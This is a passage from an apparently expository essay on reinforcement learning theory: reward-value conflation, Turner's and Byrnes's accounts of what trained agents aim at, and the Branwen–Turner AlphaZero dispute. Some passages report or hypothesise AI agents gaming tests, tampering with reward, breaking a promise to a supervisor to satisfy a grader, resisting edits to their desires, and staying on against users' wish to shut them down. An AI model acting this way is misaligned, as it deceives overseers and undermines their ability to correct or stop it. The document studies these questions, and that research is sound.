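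If $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a round trip lasts 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best any agent can do. The worst an agent can do is reach the halfway state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the reward estimate is correct for the common and final states but assigns the halfway state 1.3 instead of −1, which is still only a fifteenth of the final state's reward.

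| What the agent does | Estimated reward per step | Actual reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making round trips | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Stays at the halfway state | 1.30 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the estimate stays at the halfway state permanently. It switches to this behaviour when the estimate for that state exceeds $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$, which is 1.25 here. The final state is worth far more per visit, but the agent can visit it only rarely, while it can collect the halfway state's small credit at every step.

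Marklund and colleagues define the bias in general as a mixture of reward and value. Up to a change of scale and a constant, the estimate equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ passes about 0.13. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the estimate earns −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The agent in the proof knows the dynamics perfectly and optimises without error, so the whole loss comes from the reward estimate. This is the situation that Ngo and colleagues warn about, carried to its limit.

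The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some low-reward state on the way to them is easy to revisit. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an agent on Atari games with a reward function learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also describe a hypothetical agent whose users want it to shut down. If its reward estimate rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent may do best by staying on and repeating those steps.

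These reward estimates come from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, not from regression on rewards the agent received. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happens within the clip. If every clip is a single step and people judge positions by their true value, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the example, a final reward of 1.08 is then enough to trap the agent.

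Training the predictor by regression gives some protection against this. An agent sitting in the halfway state would receive −1 at every step, and further training would pull the prediction down from 1.3. Once it fell below 1.25, the agent would leave. The protection ends if training stops. It also doesn't cover states that the agent never visits, such as the coin's new cell in the corridor, or cases where engineers have built the same mistake into the reward function by rewarding the agent for progress.

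### Desires that the reward signal keeps editing

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how safety problems might arise in AI that learns as the brain does, builds this correction process into his version of the view. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he describes a model-based agent as an agent with desires joined to a simple-minded "demon" that edits them. The desires are the learned reward predictor and value function, and the demon is the learning rule in an actual system. If the agent gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward signal turns out to be −5, the demon shrinks the gap by adjusting the desire attached to whatever the agent had in mind at the time. It does this without understanding the world or what the desires mean.

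One can call the whole system a reward maximiser, because the editing keeps pushing the desires towards the reward function. But the planning part tries to get what it currently desires, which Byrnes thinks is generally not the reward signal. He uses "desire" to mean whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it could do either, including cravings and habits as well as considered aims.

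Byrnes argues that a planner aims at what it has learned, rather than at the reward function it learned from, because only the learned part is available when the agent plans. An agent can observe the rewards for what it does, but it cannot query the reward function about a future it is only imagining. Byrnes gives the example of an AI with a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. No one could write a reward function that takes such an idea as input and returns a score, but a learned value function could score it because it works on the AI's own concepts.

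Byrnes thinks more training is unlikely to make an advanced agent's learned scores match the real rewards, because its world would keep changing, it would have far too many possible actions to try, and some actions could not be undone. In a small example of the same problem, Dreamer kept avoiding the lava in Balloch's grid world after it had become safe. If the scores did come to match the rewards, the distinction between them would stop mattering.

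The microscope example goes beyond present agents. In PlaNet and TD-MPC2, the networks that score plans take in a vector describing a whole imagined situation, not separate ideas. But these agents must also score imagined futures without access to the reward function, so the more basic point still applies to them.

Byrnes also answers the objection that learning about rewards is just learning about the world. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) distinguishes two learning processes in the brain and in the kind of AI he expects, one that learns from observations and one that learns from reward. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without changing their desires, while enjoying a new activity makes them want to do it again. By this distinction, a reward predictor belongs with desires because the reward signal trains it. Goal misgeneralization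 then occurs when an agent has learned too little from reward in the relevant situations, so it keeps desires that more reward data would have changed.

The test is easier to apply to Byrnes's examples than to Dreamer, because Dreamer's reward loss also trains the shared layers that encode observations. The same error signal therefore changes both what the agent represents and how it scores those representations.

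If the predictor is a desire, an agent able to think about its own training should often resist having it edited. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes compares this with a person who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person would not choose to be deluded into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they judge that option by what they care about now. Byrnes similarly avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them, and an agent might likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. An agent that cared about reward and treated its predictor as a belief about it would instead look for evidence that the predictor was wrong.

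Existing planners cannot settle which of these is right. PlaNet does score all its imagined futures with its current predictor, as Byrnes's account requires. But those futures do not include changes to its own networks, so it has no way to prefer or avoid them. (Byrnes treats resistance as a strong default with exceptions, since people sometimes welcome changes in what they want.)

His account changes the view in one respect, by counting the value function as a desire alongside the reward predictor. In the corridor, adding the old value function made a planner that looks four moves ahead turn away from the coin. If the goal is whatever ranks the plans, this agent's goal cannot be the reward predictor alone. Ngo and colleagues also allow for agents that evaluate plans with a value function instead. The view is therefore better stated as a claim about everything that enters the planner's score.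 The reward predictor is sometimes the largest part of that score and sometimes negligible.

### Agents that never consult the predictor

The view is harder to defend for agents such as Dreamer, which use the predictor only to train a policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classifies such methods separately from those that plan with a learned model. Once trained, a Dreamer agent acts without using its reward predictor, so it is hard to see how the predictor could be its goal.

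Byrnes points out that a desire need not have affected anything yet. He wants to visit Paris, for example, but has never been. That desire could still affect a later decision, though, whereas the reward predictor in a fully trained Dreamer agent could not.

A better reply is that the policy now contains the goal. Ngo and colleagues say that a single network trained without any explicit model could plan towards goals if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives evidence that this can happen. It examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple probes could decode from the agent's activations where it planned to push each box. In some episodes, the agent at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed its plan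 within the first few steps to send one of them elsewhere.

So a policy can plan without consulting a reward predictor, and a Dreamer policy might do so too. Such agents could then still have goals, but the reward predictor would not be the goal. The policy's goal would be whatever its training produced. It might resemble the predictor's ranking in situations that the imagined rollouts covered, but could differ elsewhere. In the corridor, all four weight pairs from the earlier table train the same policy, so nobody could infer the policy's goal from the predictor. The view is convincing for agents that plan with the predictor, but for the others it explains only where their goals may have come from.

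### Values in the way an agent divides up the world

Another objection applies even to planners. Some philosophical work on human decision-making argues that a person's values lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities, not only in how they score them. Someone who has given up a religious diet may sincerely no longer care about its rules, yet still plan dinner by asking "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and so choose different dinners than they otherwise would. On this argument, the person is still partly attached to the old values, even though their current likes and dislikes wouldn't reveal it. If so, no single output of a mind contains all its values.

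*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) also ties goals to how an agent represents states. It cites theoretical work suggesting that rewards and value functions cannot fully express every meaningful goal. But for an agent whose planner ranks everything by one number, this seems to limit which goals the agent can have rather than show that its goal is somewhere else.

The argument about divisions is stronger. Suppose the corridor agent's encoder never learned to register the coin and passes on only "end here". The agent then cannot seek the coin, whatever weight it gives that input, and an engineer could not install the correct reward predictor because there would be no coin input to connect it to. The agent's indifference to coins would come from its encoder. Something similar happened with the turbofan engine, where the encoder trained on reward discarded information about wear.

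The best reply is that dividing states does not rank them. Two agents can share an encoder that registers both the coin and the end, but have reward predictors with opposite weights and walk in opposite directions. The encoder limits which goals are possible, and the predictor determines which one the agent has. Under the philosophical argument itself, some artificial agents are an exception. If designers fix the rewards first and then choose whatever division of states serves them best, the division reflects values already present elsewhere. It counts as part of what an agent values only when it has some other source, such as habit, language or upbringing in people, and still reveals something about what matters to the agent.

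Learned encoders fall somewhere in between. Dreamer's encoder learns mostly from reconstructing images rather than from reward. But an encoder trained to preserve as much of the image as possible reflects little of what the agent cares about. An encoder trained mainly on reward reflects more, although much of that comes from the reward itself. The objection therefore seems weaker for these agents than for people. It does show that a predictor's weights mean nothing without the encoder that feeds them, so copying the weights into an agent with a different encoder would not copy the goal.

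## The view that reward shapes the agent without becoming its target

A fully trained Dreamer agent acts without its reward predictor, so any influence the predictor has on it comes from training. On the second of the four views, the same is true of reward in general. Reward changes an agent's network during training, and afterwards the agent pursues whatever those changes have led it to pursue, which may not be reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner wrote about model-free agents, most of which have no reward predictor, so applying the argument to Dreamer takes an extra step.

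### Two claims about reward

An optimization target is what a system's own decisions aim at. Turner denies that reward is the optimization target in two senses. First, Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above everything else. Second, Turner thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening some of the agent's computations and weakening others. People often treat it instead as a utility function, which expresses how good each outcome is. Reward shaping, where engineers give extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning, fits Turner's view. For example, an engineer might reward a robot for facing a door without thinking that facing doors is good in itself.

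To make the prediction more precise, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person who likes pizza would qualify if they reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without qualifying. But the definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

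Turner's main example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can. Whenever the robot succeeds, a person presses a button that delivers reward. The robot's network is processing information about the trash at these moments, so reward strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward, and considers pressing it. It can predict that pressing it would make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its training has made it want that. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, since a robot that had trained itself to press buttons would put away less trash. Quintin Pope, who developed the argument with Turner, adds that the robot might still want to control the button, but to stop anyone from changing its values rather than to get reward.

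The example depends on what the robot was thinking about when the reward arrived. Turner accepts that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more motivated by reward. He also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He therefore expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but only as a secondary motive.

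### How reward enters the update

The mechanism is easiest to see in REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams described in 1992. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and goes on to collect the return $G_t$, the method changes the policy's weights $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has one number for each weight and gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more probable. The update multiplies this gradient by the return, which is a single number, and by the step size $\alpha$. Doubling the return doubles the change, and a negative return reverses it. The return is not an input to the policy, so the policy can get better at earning reward without representing reward.

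The update does raise the expected return on average. For a single decision,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, G(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; \sum_a G(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[G]$$

The training procedure therefore moves the policy towards higher reward, whatever the policy itself is aiming at. People can easily confuse the procedure's effect with the policy's aim. Turner describes a dispute with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said at a workshop that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. One reader suggested that Bengio meant the training procedure and Turner meant the trained policy, but Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about trained policies in new situations.

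A model-free agent in the corridor shows how a policy can learn from reward without representing it. Suppose the agent decides once, in cell 5, which way to go, and then keeps walking. It goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-u})$, where

$$u = w_{\text{coin}} \cdot (\text{coin side}) + w_{\text{end}} \cdot (\text{end side})$$

"Coin side" is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. "End side" is always 2, because the end is always to the right and is easier to see than the coin. With both weights at zero, the agent goes right half the time. Going left earns no reward, so those episodes leave the weights unchanged. Going right earns a reward of 1, and with a step size of 0.2 the first such episode moves the weights to 0.1 and 0.2. Later ones keep them in the ratio 1 to 2. By the time the weights reach 1 and 2, the agent goes right 99% of the time.

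If someone now moves the coin to cell 3, "coin side" becomes −1 and $u$ falls from 5 to 3, so the agent still goes right 95% of the time. This agent has the same fault as the reward predictor in the earlier corridor example, but it contains no estimate of reward. The reward of 1 was used only in the updates, which have ended.

### The argument from selection

Turner gives two reasons to doubt that training produces agents that seek reward just because it keeps whatever earns high reward. First, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but this did not become their main aim. Second, he argues that selecting for reward means selecting equally for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In the corridor, every rewarded episode ended at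 the coin and at the right end, so training gave seeking reward no advantage over seeking the coin or the right end.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) reach a similar conclusion about advanced AI. An AI could earn the maximum reward because it wants reward, or because it has some other long-term aim and needs to do well in training to keep its influence. It could also have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Training alone does not determine which of these motivations an AI develops. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is plausible because it is simple, and that several closely related motives are plausible for the same reason.

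Turner's second reply works best when reward always matches the intended task, but in real training the two often differ. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that an AI that only wants to pass correct tests of its code will earn less reward than one that also satisfies mistaken tests. Training then favours seeking reward over wanting to do the task as intended, though an AI that wants to pass every test would earn just as much as one that seeks reward.

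Variety in training may be a bigger problem for Turner's position. An agent with many separate drives needs a new one for each new kind of task, while an agent that seeks reward can do well as soon as it works out what earns reward. Turner recognized in 2022 that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task's own skills get strengthened only by that task. He answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

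*Physics of RL* (2026) models this question mathematically. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to the task, and both approaches can eventually earn full reward. The more often the agent uses an approach, the faster it improves at it, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Reasoning about reward can take over even if its starting probability is very low, provided that there are enough different tasks, it starts with an advantage in skill, and it carries over at least as well as the specific skills. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as entirely separate, which its author considers unrealistic.

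When two patterns of thought earn equal reward, the one that starts out more common tends to win. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows this for a policy that chooses among patterns, where each pattern's score $\theta_i$ sets its probability $\pi_i$ through a softmax. The average update is

$$\Delta \theta_i \propto \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the pattern's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose an agent seeks the coin in 20% of attempts, seeks reward in 10% and fails in the rest. Both successful patterns earn 1, and the average is 0.3. With a step size of 1, the coin-seeking score rises by 0.14 and the reward-seeking score by 0.07, so coin-seeking goes from 2 times as common to about 2.15 times. The gap keeps growing from there. Had reward-seeking started out ahead, it would have gained in the same way.

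Geodesic presents this as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about real systems, but it fits Turner's argument closely. An agent that starts from random weights has no concept of reward and hardly ever thinks about it. The same reasoning would count against his prediction for an agent that already thought about reward often.

### Convergence theorems and exploration

Some algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee that they will find the policy with the highest return. Turner argues that if this applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of values and repeatedly updates every entry:

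$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Suppose a drug 50 moves away gives a reward of 1,000, while a coin next to the agent gives 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of setting out for the drug settles at $0.9^{49} \times 1000$, or about 5.7, so the agent ignores the coin and heads for the drug.

Value iteration can do this because it has every reward from the start. For algorithms that learn by experience, the guarantees usually require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents and that they will not explore their way into wireheading. Limited exploration similarly kept Balloch's Dreamer agents from discovering that the lava had become safe.

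The corridor policy cannot learn from an option that the agent never tries. Suppose it has a third input that is 1 when a reward button is within reach. If the button is never within reach during training, this input is always 0, and so is every update to its weight. The weight therefore keeps its initial value, however much reward the button would have delivered.

This argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must produce reward seekers, but it does not show that reinforcement learning won't produce them. An agent might accidentally press the button that delivers its reward, and the reward would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. An agent might also learn about the button without encountering it, for example by reading.

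### Language models and their graders

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would know nothing about reward that early. He withdrew this argument for language models in December 2025. Language models learn about reward from the text they train on before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he once did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He would consider this prediction wrong if a model chose higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without being told or shown to do so, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

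The last condition reflects the same essay's distinction between specification gaming and optimizing reward. Language models often cheat in training, for instance by writing code that outputs the answers a test expects. People call this reward hacking and sometimes take it as proof that the models seek reward. Turner calls it specification gaming, which means finding an unintended solution that scores well. A reward optimizer would instead try to raise the number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic gradually led a model towards doing this and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's original essay, agrees that agents are not reward-seekers by definition, but he counts cheating on tests as an example of reward-seeking.

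Turner takes a 2025 coding experiment as support for his account of reinforcement. Researchers trained a model only on answers that did not cheat, although its written reasoning had often discussed cheating. Afterwards the model cheated more, so the content of its reasoning affected what it learned. Because the training text included that reasoning, the result is weaker evidence about computations that never appear in a model's output.

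The most direct test so far found that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it believes a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want tasks completed. The models were given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an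 early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The method also detected a large increase in sensitivity to the grader in a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The upward trend across o3 versions comes from a single training run, and the method cannot tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The condition in which the grader rewarded honesty comes closest to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The late version mostly gave up the task when it believed this would earn approval, even though it also believed the company's leaders wanted the task done. But it did not tamper with the reward signal, so the result would not meet Turner's criteria. A model that seeks approval can also be mistaken about how to get it. OpenAI notes that a model may realise it is in a safety evaluation and still wrongly conclude that the grader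 rewards obeying every instruction. This mistake differs from the corridor policy's fault, because that policy has no beliefs about reward.

### The predictor as Dreamer's teacher

Turner's 2022 essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In a footnote, he says he would expect similar conclusions for model-based ones. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward. He thinks AIXI would probably optimize reward, but he does not expect this of tree search in which a neural network evaluates the positions where the search stops. Critics dispute this last point for AlphaZero, DeepMind's agent for chess and Go. He suggests that the key factor is probably how much of the agent's computation comes from search at run time.

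By that measure, Dreamer belongs with the model-free agents, because it does no search when it acts. The essay does not discuss Dreamer, so what it implies about reward predictors is an application of Turner's argument rather than part of it. Leaving out some scaling, DreamerV3 updates its policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(R_t^{\lambda} - \hat v_t\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

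This update is REINFORCE with a different multiplier, the gap between the imagined return and the value function's estimate. The predictor's output still only scales the update, so the policy no more needs to represent predicted reward than a model-free policy needs to represent real reward. On this account, the predictor scores the policy's imagined attempts during training and has no role afterward.

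(The first version of Dreamer, from 2019, calculated how a small change in each action would change the predicted return. Its predictor therefore affected the direction of the update as well as its size, but still only during training.)

A policy also learns the errors of the reward predictor used to train it. Suppose the corridor agent has recorded a few steps in a corridor with the coin in cell 3, without reaching either the coin or the end. Dreamer can start imagined rollouts from those steps. With the faulty predictor, going left from cell 5 is again worth 0.162 and going right 0.472. If the policy currently goes each way half the time, an accurate estimate of its predicted return is 0.317. Going right is worth 0.155 more than this and going left 0.155 less, so each update makes the policy more likely to head for the empty end. With the correct predictor, the same update rule would train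 the policy to fetch the coin.

Real experience can correct the mistake in two stages. When the agent reaches the empty end and receives no reward, the predictor updates first. The policy changes later, once it has been trained on rollouts that the corrected predictor has scored. If training stops between the two stages, the agent has an accurate predictor but a policy that still takes it to the empty end.

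Unlike in Turner's model-free agents, predicting reward also shapes the features that Dreamer's policy takes as input. The policy can therefore use information about which situations bring reward, and training could reinforce that use. But this information concerns things like coins and finish lines. It does not include the fact that a reward signal exists, which a language model has learned.

The teacher account does not fit PlaNet, which has no policy to teach. Turner's prediction could still hold there, because predicted reward and the reward signal are different things. If pressing a button delivered enormous reward but PlaNet's predictor predicted none, predicted reward would not lead the planner to press it.

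## The view that planning agents aim at reward itself

On the third view, a planner that ignores a reward button because its predictor predicts no reward there still aims at reward but is wrong about the button. Its reward predictor contains its beliefs about what brings reward. Its goal lies in its fixed planning rule, which is to choose whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. Training changes the beliefs but not the rule, so the corridor agent that walks to the empty end is looking for reward in the wrong place.

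### AIXI's beliefs and its rule

The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program that reads the agent's actions and outputs both. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In simplified form, AIXI picks the plan that maximises

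$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big[r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m\big]$$

Here $k$ is the current step and $m$ is the last step of the agent's life. The sum runs over every program $q$ that would have produced everything the agent has seen so far. The bracket is the total reward the agent would get from that program by following the plan, which can specify different actions for different observations. The program's length in bits is $\ell(q)$, so each extra bit halves its weight.

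Suppose that after training in the corridor only two programs remain. One gives reward for reaching the coin and is 10 bits long, and the other gives reward for reaching the right end and is 8 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, so AIXI gives the coin program a probability of 20% and the end program 80%. It therefore expects a reward of 0.2 from the coin alone and 0.8 from the end alone, just as the trained predictor does. If someone moved the coin to cell 3, and each episode ended at the first of the two places the agent reached, AIXI would start by walking to the empty end. When it got no reward there, it would discard the end program and, following the same rule with its new beliefs, go to the coin in every later episode.

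*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI treats both possible dynamics and possible reward functions as hypotheses about the world, and plans with its combined belief about them as its "world model". Its reward predictions are therefore fully part of its world model, but AIXI maximises reward by definition. So even if a reward predictor belongs to an agent's world model, reward may still be the agent's goal.

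Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI by replacing the bracket in the formula with other utility functions, which score the agent's whole history and need not depend on reward. This leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. An earlier agent of this kind seeks surprise. It could predict every reward as well as AIXI does and treat rewards as just another observation. Since the two agents would share all their beliefs, the difference between their goals must lie in the rule for choosing actions.

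AIXI can also be badly wrong about reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a starting belief that the agent will never receive reward again if it departs from a particular policy. As long as that policy yields some reward, AIXI follows it and never collects the evidence that would disprove the belief. An observer might conclude that following the policy was AIXI's goal, when AIXI was following it only to avoid losing reward.

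### When a prediction works as a belief

Like AIXI, PlaNet picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, but it may be seeking high predictions rather than reward itself. While the predictor stays fixed, an agent that seeks reward and believes the predictor makes the same choices as one that simply seeks high predictions. Their choices differ when the agent could learn something. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to bring enough extra reward later.

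Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes in each episode. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it gives 1. Opening the second box lowers the expected reward in the current episode from 0.5 to 0.2. If the box does give 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 in every later episode, so the expected gain from trying it is 0.1 per later episode. AIXI would therefore try the second box if more than three episodes remained after the current one. PlaNet would compare 0.2 with 0.5 and open the first box every time, unless random exploration made it do otherwise. The futures it imagines never include a change in its own predictions, so its planning assigns no value to testing them.

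For this reason, the third view fits AIXI better than it fits PlaNet. AIXI uses its reward predictions as beliefs that might be wrong and are sometimes worth checking, while PlaNet uses its predictions only as scores.

No one can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculation. Turner doubts that real agents trained by reinforcement learning come to resemble it as they improve. Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that combines a data-compression method with tree search. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules, but these are small environments, and the results don't show whether larger agents will resemble AIXI.

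### Branwen and Turner on AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a more practical test, since it plans by tree search and plays better than any human. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains that when AlphaZero's search reaches a finished game, the position gets the actual score (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). When the search stops at an unfinished position, a neural network estimates the outcome. The value of a move is the average of these scores and estimates over all the simulations that passed through it.

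Turner does not expect this kind of search to optimize reward. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, mocked his 2022 essay for treating planning systems as an annoying exception. Branwen argued that people plan and advanced AI systems will too, so an account of reinforcement learning that leaves out planning misses the most important case.

Turner replied that his claim also holds for AlphaZero. Its network learned to evaluate positions from a reward signal, and the search then built on those evaluations. Turner thinks this doesn't imply that the whole system aims at reward. It may instead aim at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He would agree with Branwen if AlphaZero's skill came mostly from searching directly for reward. But AlphaZero still plays extremely well without any search, which suggests to him that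 the learned evaluator accounts for most of its skill.

Branwen answered that the search corrects the evaluator. As the tree grows, more of its branches end in finished games with real scores. In the limit, the tree contains the complete game, and any error in the network's estimates disappears. If capturing a piece is a bad idea in some position, a large enough search will show this, and the program will not capture it. Branwen compared the network to a cache, which stores answers so that a program doesn't have to work them out again. A cache makes a program faster but does not change what it computes.

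He also pointed out that Go programs give up territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. This fits their reward, which depended only on who won, not on the margin. A system that had come to value territory for its own sake would not play this way.

This is good evidence that such programs have not settled on an obvious substitute like territory. But it doesn't distinguish a program that aims at winning from one that aims at reward, because in Go the two always coincide. Turner counts winning as a correlate of reward, while Branwen treats it as the reward itself, so their disagreement is partly about words, as Turner suggested during the exchange.

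### Complete search and finite search

Branwen's claim about the limit is correct. The MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), notes that this type of tree search converges on perfect play in two-player games like chess and Go. Turner does not dispute the claim, and says that a system searching all the way to the rewards would optimize reward.

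But convergence can be very slow. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) discusses a proof that the error of one version of tree search shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations. Chang adds that in the worst case the time and memory needed depend on the number of possible states, which is astronomical in Go. The proof concerns search without a neural network, so AlphaZero may do better in practice. But it runs only 800 simulations per move, and most of these stop far from the end of the game.

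How much the network's errors matter therefore depends on how many simulations reach a finished game. Suppose a move actually loses, so every finished game beyond it scores −1, but the network rates the unfinished positions at 0.6. If a tenth of the simulations reach the end of a game, the move's average is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.44$$

and AlphaZero prefers it to a certain draw. If half of them do, the average is −0.2 and AlphaZero takes the draw. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, make the general point that superhuman play need not be perfect play. They study the gap in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for a program's moves to be compared with exact solutions.

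Suppose someone changed AlphaZero's scoring after training so that a loss counted as 1 and a win as −1, but left the network as it was. In the endgame, where many simulations reach the end of the game, AlphaZero would start trying to lose, which fits Branwen's account. It would still play to win in the opening, where it would rely almost entirely on its network, and this fits Turner's account.

The comparison with a cache fails in the opening, because an ordinary cache returns only answers the program has already worked out, while AlphaZero's network also estimates positions that no search has examined. The change in scoring would also make all the network's stored answers out of date. Further training would correct them, and Branwen relies on this when he says that reward eventually wins out. Elsewhere he concedes that the outer training process might stop, or work too slowly to matter.

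### Converging on predicted reward

Branwen's argument about AlphaZero applies only partly to an agent with a learned reward predictor, because engineers give AlphaZero the rules of its game, including how to tell who has won. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that AlphaZero uses the true result at the end of a game, while MuZero always uses its network's prediction. More search brings MuZero closer to the best plan according to its own model, but that plan is actually the best only if the model is right.

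In the corridor, the coin is in cell 3 and the agent is in cell 5. Two planners share the old value function, which depends only on the distance to the right end. One plans with the real rules and the other with the trained predictor. For simplicity, each compares only two plans, walking straight left and walking straight right.

| Moves searched | With the real rules | With the learned predictor |
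|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left 0.478, right 0.590: goes right | Left 0.478, right 0.590: goes right |
| 2 to 4 | Left 0.810, right 0.590: goes left | Left 0.162, right 0.590: goes right |
| 5 or more | Left 0.810, right 0: goes left | Left 0.162, right 0.472: goes right |

The planner with the real rules makes a mistake only when it looks one move ahead. If it looks two moves ahead it finds the coin, and if it looks five ahead it also finds that the end is empty. The other planner moves right however far it searches, and only new experience or an engineer could correct its predictor. In practice, MuZero gained little from searching beyond about 100 simulations per move in Atari games, presumably because its model was less accurate there than in Go.

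For agents like PlaNet and MuZero, the convergence argument shows only that a large enough search will maximise predicted reward. That would be true whether the predictor is the agent's goal or its belief about reward, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either description.

### The switching bandit

Branwen also argued that an agent trained without any model or planner can come to aim at reward. His example uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Only one lever pays at a time, and every so often they swap.

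The first network in the example has no memory and no input. It only chooses a lever, and REINFORCE trains it while the left lever gives reward, so it learns to pull left every time. Then training stops and the reward moves to the right lever. The network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. If training resumes, it slowly learns to pull right, and it has to relearn after every swap. Branwen agrees that reward is not this network's target.

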